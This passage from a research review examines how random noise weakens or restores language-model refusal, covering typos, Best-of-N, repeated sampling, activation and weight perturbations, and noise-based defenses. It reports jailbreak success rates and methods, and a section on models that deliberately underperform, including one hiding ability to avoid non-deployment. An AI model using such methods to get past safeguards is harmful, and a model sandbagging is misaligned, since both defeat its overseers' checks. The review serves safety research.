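| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +20.2 |
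| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +18.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +17.6 | +20.4 |

On the first five models, all safety-trained and open, the most effective single kind of change added between 11.6 and 21.6 points. On GPT-4o, deleting characters added 9.3 points. The starting rates are well above zero because SORRY-Bench includes requests for medical advice and religious promotion, which many models answer, so some of the gain is probably on borderline requests. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that stressed safety lowered Llama 2's starting rate to 4.2%, but deleting characters still added 6.9 points.

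On every model in the table except Mistral, character changes increased harmful answers by about twice as much as inserted strings, or more. Vega and colleagues hypothesize that tokenization explains the difference. An inserted string leaves most of the request's tokens intact, whereas scattered typos split familiar words into unusual tokens. The model can still interpret the request, but the token sequence no longer resembles the examples in its safety training. Two other results are consistent with this hypothesis. Raising the share of changed characters from 5% to 10% tended to increase the effect of character changes but hardly changed the effect of inserted strings, and Arditi and colleagues had found that a random suffix didn't suppress the refusal direction. The hypothesis is untested, and testing it would require an experiment that changes the tokens but keeps the characters the same.

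Larger models tended to be safer, but not always. With character changes, the success rate for Qwen 2 was 23 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, but only 12 points lower at 7 billion. Phi 3 Medium did 7 points worse than the much smaller Phi 3 Mini.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Rounding to 8 bits changed most success rates very little. Rounding Llama 3's weights to 4 bits raised the success rate of unedited requests by only 1 point, but that of requests with character changes by 15 points. The rounding and the character changes each left most refusals intact, but did much more damage together. Llama 2 hardly changed at 4 bits, and Qwen 2 7B seemed to become safer, though Vega and colleagues found that its answers had just become worse.

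Random typos are a weak attack compared with PAIR. On Llama 3.1, PAIR added 83 points with 27 tries, while the best random change added 19 with 25 tries when one success was enough. But the random method keeps the request's meaning, while PAIR often softens it. In one example, the request was for an insulting comment about a child's ballet performance. The version with typos produced the insult, while PAIR produced something closer to constructive criticism, which the judge also counted as a success.

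### Randomness from sampling alone

Most chatbots sample their answers, so Vega and colleagues repeated the test at temperature 1, with 25 sampled answers per request. The last column applies the one-hit rule to edited requests, as the researchers did for unedited ones:

| Model | Unedited, greedy | Unedited, 25 samples | Character changes, 25 samples | Character changes, any hit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
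| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 26.0% | 30.4% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 34.0% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 40.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 77.3% | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% | 78.4% |

Asking the same question 25 times without typos raised the attack's success rate by 11 to 46 points. Vega and colleagues report that adding typos to repeated sampling mostly hurts the attacker. This is partly because they count an edited request as a success only after two or three hits, but an unedited one after a single hit. If one hit counts for both, typos help the attacker on four of the six models and hurt on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. The true effect probably lies between the last two columns, since the one-hit rule counts more judge errors as successes on edited requests. Much of the apparent fragility to typos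 also appears when the same request is repeated without them.

To measure this instability, Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, on each of four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed outcome, with an average of 24.9% across the models. These figures overstate how often a refusal turns into compliance, because a partial answer counts as a third outcome. The average falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Judge errors account for some of the remaining changes. On Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, the judge gave mixed labels to five identical answers for at least 9 of the 81 prompts that changed.

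The unstable prompts are mostly those where the harm is debatable. On Llama 3.1, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Higher temperatures didn't make compliance more common on average. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. But sampling noise made the outcome less predictable, so someone who is refused may get a harmful answer by asking again. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one answer complied, and in half of these an attacker would need about two tries or fewer.

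A model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it if asked many more times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 at temperature 0.8, the default setting in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one try each, no request succeeded. With 100 tries each, all 50 succeeded according to phrase matching, and half succeeded according to a stricter judge that also scored how specific and convincing an answer was. The lower figure is more credible because some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. If all the requests were equally hard, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would mean about 0.7% per try, so a single pass through all 50 would usually produce no successes.

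### Best-of-N and thousands of tries

Best-of-N makes random edits to a prompt and samples an answer to each version until one attempt succeeds. Hughes, Price and colleagues tested it in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) on 159 harmful requests and the leading models of that year. With up to 10,000 tries per request at temperature 1, it succeeded on 89% of requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unedited try had succeeded on 0.6% with Claude and none with Gemini. Most of the successes on GPT-4o and Claude took at most 100 tries. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, which matters because *A Coin Flip for Safety* traced a disproportionate share of Best-of-N's success to judge errors. However, they counted incomplete answers as successes if the answers contained relevant information.

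After 500 tries on the three models above, Best-of-N had succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as resampling the unedited request, so the edits clearly helped. It also worked at temperature 0, where nearly all the variation comes from the edits, with success rates 0.7 to 27.7 points lower than at temperature 1. Differences between the tests probably explain most of the apparent conflict with Vega and colleagues' result. SORRY-Bench has many requests that a model will answer if asked a few times, so sampling alone gets most of the available successes within 25 tries. Hughes and colleagues tested requests that the models refused almost every time, and edits seem to matter most when resampling rarely works.

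A prompt that succeeds once often fails when it is run again. Hughes and colleagues reran each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. At temperature 0, most worked either nearly every time or almost never. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tested Best-of-N and three other attacks on five open models and found that success rates can drop sharply when a jailbreak must pass ten evaluation runs instead of one, because the stricter test removes prompts that passed by luck. Low repeatability matters little when an attacker needs only one usable answer, but it matters a great deal for a defense that relies on a majority vote.

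Two further patterns in the data call for an explanation. The first is that requests that took many tries on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Difficulty thus seems to belong largely to the request. The second is the shape of the curve as tries accumulate. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the success rate after $N$ tries,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a N^{-b},$$

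and used the first 1,000 tries to predict the result after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 points on text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high success rates. In later tests by Coalson and Hong, Best-of-N had succeeded on 91.4% of requests with Llama 2 after 1,200 tries and on 98% after 3,600.

### A barrier for the prompt and a barrier for the noise

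In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli proposed a model that accounts for both patterns. Most of the experiments add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the user's text, as embedding smoothing does, and leave the surrounding chat format clean. Hase and colleagues stopped GCG on Vicuna with Gaussian noise at a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.04, and Biroli used 0.015 on Llama 3.1 and 0.038 to 0.048 on two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The same type of noise that breaks an optimized suffix can evidently also break a refusal. However, the $\sigma$ values aren't directly comparable, because embeddings differ in scale by up to a factor of ten between model families. Biroli also didn't test the directional noise that RESTA's best results relied on.

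Biroli made 100 noisy copies of each of 400 harmful requests and sampled 300 answers to each copy, with smaller runs for three of the five models. This design separates the effect of the noise from the randomness of sampling. Answers to the same copy vary because of sampling, but if a model complies with some copies of a request far more often than with others, the noise is responsible.

The model borrows an idea from chemistry, where a reaction happens only if the molecules get over an energy barrier and a higher barrier makes this exponentially less likely. For prompt $b$ and noisy copy $a$, the probability that one answer complies is

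$$p_{b,a} = e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T},$$

capped at 1, where $T$ is the sampling temperature. The first barrier, $\alpha_b$, is fixed for the prompt and is the same for every noisy copy. The second, $\eta_{b,a}$, depends on the noise. The model draws it anew for each copy from an exponential distribution with rate $\beta_b$, so its average height is $1/\beta_b$. Temperature helps an answer over the second barrier but not the first. Biroli tested this by predicting the results at four other temperatures from the data at $T = 1$, and the error was 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than if temperature acted on both barriers.

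Averaging over all possible noise gives the success rate of a fresh noisy copy:

$$q_b = e^{-\alpha_b} \cdot \frac{\beta_b T}{1 + \beta_b T}.$$

The first factor is the compliance rate under the most favorable noise, and the second is the reduction from the random barriers. Prompts differ in both $\alpha_b$ and $\beta_b$. Five numbers describe this variation for a given model and type of noise: the average and spread of $\alpha_b$, the average and spread of $\log \beta_b$, and the correlation between the two. Converted into more familiar quantities, the fitted averages look like this:

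| Model | Compliance under the most favorable noise | Average random barrier | Typical compliance per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 57% | 0.1 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 12% | 8.1 | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | 16% | 2.5 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 63% | 7.2 | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 7% | 0.4 | 5% |

The first two rows show what the training of a chat model adds. At the same noise strength, the base model complied about half the time, and training raised both barriers. The last two rows have nearly the same compliance per try for opposite reasons. Gemma has a high fixed barrier and a low random one, so all noisy copies of a request are about equally unlikely to comply. Llama has hardly any fixed barrier. Most noisy copies get a refusal, but an unlucky draw of noise can remove most of the protection. (Biroli set the noise strength separately for each model, so that the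 typical request succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. The last column is therefore not a safety ranking.)

The model also explains why successes are hard to repeat. At $T = 1$, a noisy copy that has worked once works again with probability

$$\frac{\langle p^2 \rangle}{\langle p \rangle} = e^{-\alpha}\,\frac{1+\beta}{2+\beta}.$$

With the fitted averages, a copy that has worked once works again about 33% of the time for Llama and about 10% for the small Qwen model, compared with less than 8% and 5% for a fresh copy. A past success is evidence that the random barrier was low on that copy, but the answer still had to get over the fixed barrier by luck. These figures are similar to the 15% to 46% that Hughes and colleagues measured on other models with other noise.

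### Why success doesn't follow a clean power law

If every prompt had the same success rate $q$, the share still unanswered after $N$ noisy copies would fall exponentially, as $(1-q)^N$. But real prompts vary in difficulty, so the easy ones succeed first and progress slows as the harder ones remain. For certain distributions of difficulty, the unanswered share follows a power law $N^{-\nu}$.

In Biroli's fit, the total barrier $E_b = -\log q_b$ follows roughly a bell curve across prompts, with mean $\mu_E$ and spread $\sigma_E$. The unanswered share is then an average over that bell curve,

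$$F(N) \approx \left\langle \exp\!\left(-N e^{-E}\right) \right\rangle_{E \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_E, \sigma_E^2)}.$$

A bell curve has very few extremely hard prompts, fewer than a constant exponent would require. The exponent therefore keeps rising, and for very large $N$ it approaches

$$\nu(N) \approx \frac{\log N - \mu_E}{\sigma_E^2}.$$

On the 7B chat version of Qwen 2.5, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000, so a power law fitted to the first tries overestimates how many requests will remain unanswered. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were off in the same direction, since $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is close to the unanswered share once most requests have succeeded. With 400 requests, the curve eventually depends on the hardest one and falls exponentially, which Biroli attributes to the size of the test set.

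Biroli fitted the model to the first 100 noisy copies and used it to predict the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 copies. On both Qwen chat models, the average error was 0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.2. A power law was off by a factor of about 2 on the 7B model. The same form also fit when Biroli changed characters in the prompt instead of adding noise to the embeddings, though with different values for the five numbers.

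A linear readout of the small Qwen model's activations, taken before the model wrote anything, explained 69% of the variation in success between noisy copies of the same prompt. Biroli then shifted the noise by one standard deviation in the direction the readout identified, which raised compliance from 5.6% to 16.4%. A shift the opposite way lowered it to 2.2%, while shifts of two and four standard deviations in a random direction left it at about 6%. So the harm depends on a small component of the noise that random draws sometimes happen to include.

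The rates are less reliable than the shape of the curve. Biroli checked 500 answers by hand and found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge, a small model from IBM's Granite family, were harmful, so the compliance rates in the table above include many false positives. A second judge was right 79% of the time and flagged 0.3% of answers, compared with Granite's 4.4%. The curve kept its shape under this stricter judge, with an even smaller prediction error. For 361 of the 400 requests, 10,000 noisy copies were still enough to produce at least one answer that both judges flagged, and about 88% of such jointly flagged answers were harmful. Answers were also at most 96 tokens long, so the judges could assess only how each one began.

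### How much of this applies to current models

Biroli's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and Hughes and colleagues' models date from 2024. Few evaluations of newer models report attack success over repeated tries, and those that do mostly use adaptive attacks, which learn from each refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, notes that reporting on a single attempt is standard practice and can understate the risk from repeated ones. VentureBeat compared system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models. It lists an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt and 63% after 100. For OpenAI's models, it lists some one-attempt rates but no rate after 100 attempts. According to another VentureBeat article, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives results for prompt injection (attacks hidden in material the model reads) but not how they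 change over repeated attempts.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to testing random typos on recent models. Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in six fixed disguises, including ciphers and split-up text. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The disguises worked in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive attack that searches many rewordings succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. Newer models thus seem to resist distorted text much better than they resist persuasion.

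Franco tried each disguise only once per request, so these results don't show what thousands of random variants would do. If random edits worked as often per try as the disguises did, and tries on the same request were independent, 100 tries would succeed on at most 16% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 4% with Fable 5. The real figures could be much lower if most successes come from a few requests, as Biroli's spread of barriers would suggest, or higher if random edits work better than fixed disguises. No public evaluation of these models seems to have tested this.

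## Noise inside the model that weakens refusal

With an open model, a researcher can add noise directly to the activations or weights, whereas random typos affect the activations only by changing the input text. Because the harmful request stays exactly as written, misspelled words can't explain a failure to refuse. Ordinary chatbot users can't add this noise, but some companies let customers adjust a model's activations through a public interface, and these adjustments can have side effects much like those of noise.

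Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added Gaussian noise to the activations of open models. The noise raised rates of harmful output by up to 27%, and deeper safety fine-tuning gave no extra protection. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, stayed largely intact. Critics of noise worry most about this combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning.

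### One random vector for the whole answer

Korznikov and colleagues tested a particularly simple kind of noise. They draw one random vector $v$ of length 1 and add it to the activation $x$ at one layer:

$$x' = x + c\,\mu\,v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of the activations at that layer and $c$ sets the strength, so $c = 0.75$ means the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. This scaling makes strengths comparable between models and layers. The same vector is added to the activations at every token of the prompt and the answer, except for the special tokens that mark the chat format. Decoding is greedy, so each vector produces exactly one answer per request.

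Adding the same noise vector at every token probably does more damage than adding fresh noise of the same length at each token. A model's attention mechanism combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages. If it weights 100 tokens equally, 100 independent noise vectors largely cancel, and their average is a tenth as long as each one. A fixed vector doesn't shrink when averaged, so it acts as a constant bias on the whole answer.

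The main experiment tested 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 harmful requests, all of which the unmodified models refused. With the vector applied at the middle layer, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases at $c = 0.75$ and Qwen 2.5 7B in 3.8% at $c = 0.5$, both within the overall range of 1% to 13%. Korznikov and colleagues chose these strengths because the models kept their general knowledge. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 1%. People checked 100 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful and found that 94 were.

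The rate varied widely with the type of request. On Llama it was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. Some of the fraud requests, such as one for a strategy to post fake customer reviews, resemble ordinary marketing, so the model may refuse them by a smaller margin.

Of the 1,000 vectors, 387 broke at least five requests on Llama and 313 did so on Qwen, so the successes were spread across many vectors in both models. The average success rates mostly explain these counts. If every vector had the same 3.8% chance of breaking each of 100 requests on Qwen, about 33% of vectors would break five or more, which is close to the observed 31%. At Llama's 4.6%, about 49% would, compared with the observed 39%. The successes on Llama were therefore somewhat more concentrated, and some vectors seem to be more dangerous than others there.

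Korznikov and colleagues also tried adding vectors that have a meaning. These came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, many of which people can label. Developers add such features to steer a model's style or topic. On one bomb-making request, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did under the same conditions. Over all 100 requests, both kinds of vector produced 4.6% compliance on Llama, although the features were added at a later layer. The most harmful features had innocent labels such as "brand identity". With that feature active, the model often opened with a disclaimer and then wrote the requested scam email. This is a problem for defenses that protect only the first few tokens.

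### Why direct cancellation is a weak explanation

Since removing the refusal direction makes a model comply, an obvious explanation is that some random vectors happen to point against it. The geometry makes this unlikely. For a fixed direction $\hat r$ of length 1 and a random one $v$ in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$:

$$\cos(v, \hat r) = \langle v, \hat r\rangle \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{1}{d}\right).$$

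Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. At $c = 0.75$, a typical random vector moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of the activation's length. Half of these vectors move it toward more refusal. The chance of a cosine below −0.1 is less than one in ten billion.

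Small cosines don't rule out cancellation, because a tiny shift might be enough. If the vectors that succeed are the 4.6% that point most strongly against refusal, their cosines would be about −0.026 or lower, so a shift of 2% of the activation's length would have to switch refusal off. That is possible for a borderline request. But then a vector that breaks a hard request should also break nearly all the easier ones, and Korznikov and colleagues found little sign of this. A vector that broke a request in one category was hardly more likely than average to break one in another, although vectors that broke hard categories were slightly more likely to break easier ones.

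They also compared the 30 most harmful autoencoder features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine of 0.027. The seven they list individually have cosines between −0.022 and 0.024, about as close to zero as random directions would be. This is decent evidence against cancellation, though the comparison covers the features and not the random vectors.

Cancellation does seem to matter for steering vectors that overlap more with the refusal direction than random vectors, which have very little component along it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for traits such as sycophancy by subtracting average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. They then combined the vectors with a simple jailbreak that makes the model begin with a set sentence. In five of six models, the vectors' cosine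 with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how they changed the attack success rate. In the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, it explained 2%. Judging by the reported statistics, each regression used only about nine vectors. But Li and colleagues also removed each vector's component along the refusal direction, and this consistently reduced the effect on safety.

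### Does noise disrupt how refusal forms?

Korznikov and colleagues propose that the model gradually works out over its early and middle layers that a request is harmful and that it should decline. They suggest that a large disturbance in those layers disrupts this process before a clear refusal signal forms. Their main evidence is that the effect depends on the layer. On the bomb-making request, random vectors worked best at layer 16 of Llama's 32 layers and fairly well in early layers, but compliance dropped sharply in late layers.

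This pattern fits the proposal, but it would also appear if any disturbance needed several layers to spread before it could change the answer. A direct test would add noise at layer 16 and measure the signal along the refusal direction a few layers later. If the noise disrupts how refusal forms, that signal should be weaker in runs where the model complies, and adding the missing part back should restore refusal. The published experiments don't include this test.

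Random noise may also weaken refusal through rescaling, which has no special link to refusal. Models like Llama rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so at $c = 0.75$ adding it makes the activation $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times as long. Rescaling then weakens every signal in the original activation by 20%, including the refusal signal, compared with the 1.2% loss from typical direct overlap. The signals behind ordinary abilities would weaken just as much, so this can only explain the results if refusal tolerates less weakening than the knowledge that MMLU tests. This mechanism is speculative, but it would explain why nearly any random direction can weaken refusal.

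One further result suggests that successful vectors do have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues took 20 random vectors that had each broken the bomb-making request, averaged them and rescaled the result to length 1. Averaging shrinks the unrelated parts of the vectors and keeps any shared part, which becomes up to about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as prominent. On the other 99 requests, the averaged vectors produced about four times as much compliance as single random ones. For Falcon 3 7B, the rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, and for Llama 3.1 70B it roughly doubled to 50.4%. On Qwen 2.5 32B, averaging made the attack weaker. (The strength here was the one that worked best on the bomb-making request, not the moderate one from the main experiment, so the model's other abilities may have suffered more.)

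So in most models, whether a random vector succeeds depends partly on a weak component that works across requests and partly on the particular request. Biroli's experiment with noise on embeddings supports this, since one learned direction mattered far more than random ones. The shared component could be the refusal direction itself, or an earlier signal that later layers turn into refusal. Comparing the averaged vector with the refusal direction at several layers would help show which it is.

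### Noise at each layer in turn

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, searched 12 open models layer by layer. They ran 100 harmful requests with noise at one layer, then repeated this for every other layer. The noise enters before each generated token, so the model reads nearly the whole prompt undisturbed. They scale each random vector $\delta$ so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation $h$:

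$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h).$$

Gu and colleagues' formula makes the noise exactly as long as the activation, because the two have the same mean, spread and number of entries, yet they describe the resulting shifts as small. Noise of this length is $c = 1$ in Korznikov and colleagues' notation, somewhat stronger than the level at which Llama's general knowledge held up.

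The success rates are far higher than those for fixed vectors:

| Model | Best single layer | At least one layer | Best single layer, gradient-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 55% | 96% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 45% | 89% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69% | 99% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 41% | 96% | 82% |

The second column is less informative because it gives the attacker one try per layer, or 28 for Qwen, and counts any success. The first column is selective too, since it reports only the worst layer. Even so, 41% to 45% is about ten times what Korznikov and colleagues found at the middle layer of the same two chat models. Stronger noise probably explains part of the gap, and the different requests and judges may explain some more. The math and common-sense scores that Gu and colleagues report seem to come from runs without noise, so it's hard to tell how much ability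 the models kept under noise, or whether refusal fails before other abilities do.

In the two chat models, the most vulnerable layers were the 14th of 28 in Qwen and the 17th of 32 in Llama, which agrees well with the sensitivity of the middle layers to fixed vectors. The noise hardly affected the processing of the prompt, so it must have worked mainly by disrupting the decision to refuse or the writing of the refusal, rather than by stopping the model from reading the request as harmful. Success and the gap between the noisy and clean predictions both rose with the length of the answer, presumably because each noisy token becomes part of the text the model continues.

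The last column of the table shows results for a vector that Gu and colleagues computed from the model's gradients instead of choosing at random. This vector nearly doubled the best-layer rate on the Llama chat model, so direction matters a good deal even at this strength. It is a bit puzzling that the printed formula adds the gradient of the loss on a harmful opening, because a small step in that direction would make the opening less likely. Either the paper reverses a sign, or a step as long as the activation is too big for this reasoning to apply.

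Gu and colleagues then trained the models to give their original answers despite noise in the vulnerable layers. After 20 training steps, they blended the new weights with the original ones to preserve ability. On held-out test cases, the best-layer success rate fell from 60% to 28% for Llama 3.2 3B, from 36% to 13% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 35% to 30% for Llama 3.1 8B (all chat versions). The models' scores on math and common-sense questions fell by at most four points. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz found that deeper safety tuning didn't protect against noise, so training may help mainly when it includes the noise itself.

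### Noise in the weights that uncovers hidden abilities

If noise tends to break the behaviors that hold an ability back before it breaks the ability, the effect shouldn't be limited to refusal. Tice and colleagues tested this on models that deliberately score badly. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights, raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five different draws of noise. Their measure is the best score with noise divided by the score without it:

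| Model and test | Reason for hiding ability | Ratio when hiding | Ratio when not hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, school science | Prompt tells it to fail | 2.44 | 1.07 |
| Phi-3 Medium, school science | Prompt tells it to fail | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | Prompt tells it to fail | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Training, unless given a password | 3.12 | 1.01 |
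| DeepSeek 7B, math | Training, unless given a password | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, math | Note says a good score prevents deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Taking the best of many noisy runs would inflate any score a little, but the values in the last column went through the same selection and barely rose. Phi-3 Medium's ratio is so high partly because its starting score was very low. In the Mistral Large experiment, the model found the note while looking through files, without any instruction to fail, and answered only 66.6% of 30 math problems correctly. Two noisy versions got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

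This result supports the idea that noise disrupts suppression before it disrupts ability, but failing on instruction is only loosely comparable to refusal. When a prompt tells a model to fail, noise might make the model worse at following that unusual instruction, so it goes back to answering normally. For a safety-trained model, refusing is the normal response to a harmful request. The password-locked models are more comparable because they were trained to hold back, and noise restored much of their ability too. Tice and colleagues also note that the method depends on noise disrupting the suppression more than the ability, which may not hold for harder tasks.

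### Small changes to the weights that leave refusal intact

The best counter-evidence comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four open chat models along random directions and measured how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests. If $\theta_i$ are the weights of layer $i$ and $d_i$ is a random direction, the new weights are

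$$\theta_i + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert\theta_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\,d_i,$$

so $\alpha = 0.1$ changes every layer by 10% of its size. Near the original weights, all four models stayed about as safe as before. Further out, safety collapsed almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin, and they found a wider one in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one. Scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually, with no comparable edge.

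The basin appeared whether the judge was a phrase matcher or a model. *HarmRLVR* (2025) later found a deep, wide basin in another safety-trained model, where 2.5% of attacks succeeded with the weights unchanged. Training that model to be harmful almost completely flattened the basin.

Outside the basin, it matters a lot which way the weights move. Peng and colleagues print answers from Llama 2 7B at five points along one random line:

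| $\alpha$ | Simple arithmetic problem | Request for a computer-virus tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| −0.25 | Correct | Complies |
| 0 | Correct | Refuses |
| +0.25 | Confused | Refuses |
| +0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

At an $\alpha$ of −0.25, the model stops refusing but still gets the arithmetic right, while at +0.25 it still refuses but gets the arithmetic wrong. These are single answers, so they don't give rates, but they show that neither refusal nor ability always fails first. The model's text stayed fluent up to an $\alpha$ of about 0.4 in either direction, so the unsafe region isn't only gibberish that a phrase-matching judge mistook for compliance.

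*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B kept an average safety score of 0.9 or higher on a standard set of harmful requests when Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.003$ was added to its weights. In follow-up tests, Tice and colleagues used the noise levels that had uncovered the most hidden general knowledge, 0.0012 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0004 for Mistral 7B. Instructed underperformance therefore seems to break under weaker noise than trained refusal does. However, the two studies tested different models, and Tice and colleagues report the best of several noise draws, while the basin figure is an average.

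The results on activations conflict with the basin less than they seem to. A model with a safety score of 0.9 can still comply with up to 10% of harmful requests, more than twice the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues found on Llama. On a set of 80 requests, 4.6% is fewer than four harmful answers, which would hardly show on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%. The same model can therefore refuse almost everything, as Peng and colleagues found, and still answer a few harmful requests, as Korznikov and colleagues found. The higher rates that Gu and colleagues found come from much stronger noise, which probably corresponds to the region outside the basin.

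Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreaks made with GCG and PAIR, and found that adding a little random noise to the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna made the models much better at resisting them. This held within the same range of weight changes in which the models kept refusing plain requests. The evidence for Llama 2 is limited because the test included only six jailbreaks for that model, four of which worked on the original version. Peng and colleagues suggest changing the weights at random before each answer as a simple defense, but warn that an attacker could optimize a prompt against many changed versions at once. Their method uses one changed model per answer and does not take a vote, as the defense by Hase and colleagues does.

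## What decides the outcome: what the noise damages and how the answers are combined

In Peng and colleagues' tests, small random changes to the weights stopped some jailbreaks, and the models still refused plain requests. In most other experiments with internal noise, models began to answer plain requests they had refused. Two factors explain much of this apparent conflict: whether the noise damages the attack more than it damages the refusal, and whether the experimenter judges the model by the majority of its noisy answers or by any single harmful one.

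### A simple model of signal and push

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a harmful request produces a refusal signal of strength $s$ inside the model, and that a jailbreak pushes against it with strength $t$. The model refuses if $s - t > 1$ and complies otherwise. If noise leaves a share $k_s$ of the signal and a share $k_t$ of the push, the model refuses a noisy copy when

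$$k_s\,s - k_t\,t > 1.$$

| Case | Signal | Push | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, no noise | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Complies |
| Suffix attack, noise leaves 90% of the signal and 20% of the push | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | Refuses |
| Semantic attack, noise leaves 90% of both | 2.7 | 2.25 | 0.45 | Complies |
| Plain request, noise leaves 30% of the signal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Complies |

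The second row is the defenders' case and the fourth is the critics'. The third shows that noise which weakens both sides equally doesn't stop a jailbreak that would otherwise succeed. This holds for any values of $s$ and $t$, because such noise multiplies the difference by a number below 1, so a difference of 1 or less stays at 1 or less. But the same noise can make a failed jailbreak succeed. With a signal of 3.5 and a push of 2.4, the difference is 1.1 and the jailbreak narrowly fails. If the noise leaves 90% of both, the difference falls to 0.99 and the jailbreak succeeds.

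The more the noise weakens the signal, the more of the push it must remove to restore refusal. In the example with a signal of 3 and a push of 2.5, noise that leaves 90% of the signal must remove more than 32% of the push, and noise that leaves half of the signal must remove more than 80%. If less than a third of the signal remains, the model answers even the plain request, so removing the entire push would not restore refusal.

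Researchers can measure something close to this difference. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) defines the refusal–affirmation gap as

$$\Delta_0 = \ell_{\text{refusal}} - \ell_{\text{affirm}},$$

where $\ell$ is the score, or logit, that the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. The first score belongs to the opening token of a refusal and the second to the opening token of a compliant answer. A jailbreak has to bring the gap below zero. Because the gap covers only the first token, it is most useful for models whose safety depends mainly on how the answer opens.

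### Why symmetric noise can't change a majority

Noise can also leave the average strength of signal and push alone and just shift the difference up or down at random. Let $m = s - t - 1$, so that the model refuses when $m$ is positive, and let the noise add a random amount $\varepsilon$ that is equally likely to be positive or negative at any given size. For a jailbreak that works, $m$ is negative, and the chance of a refusal is

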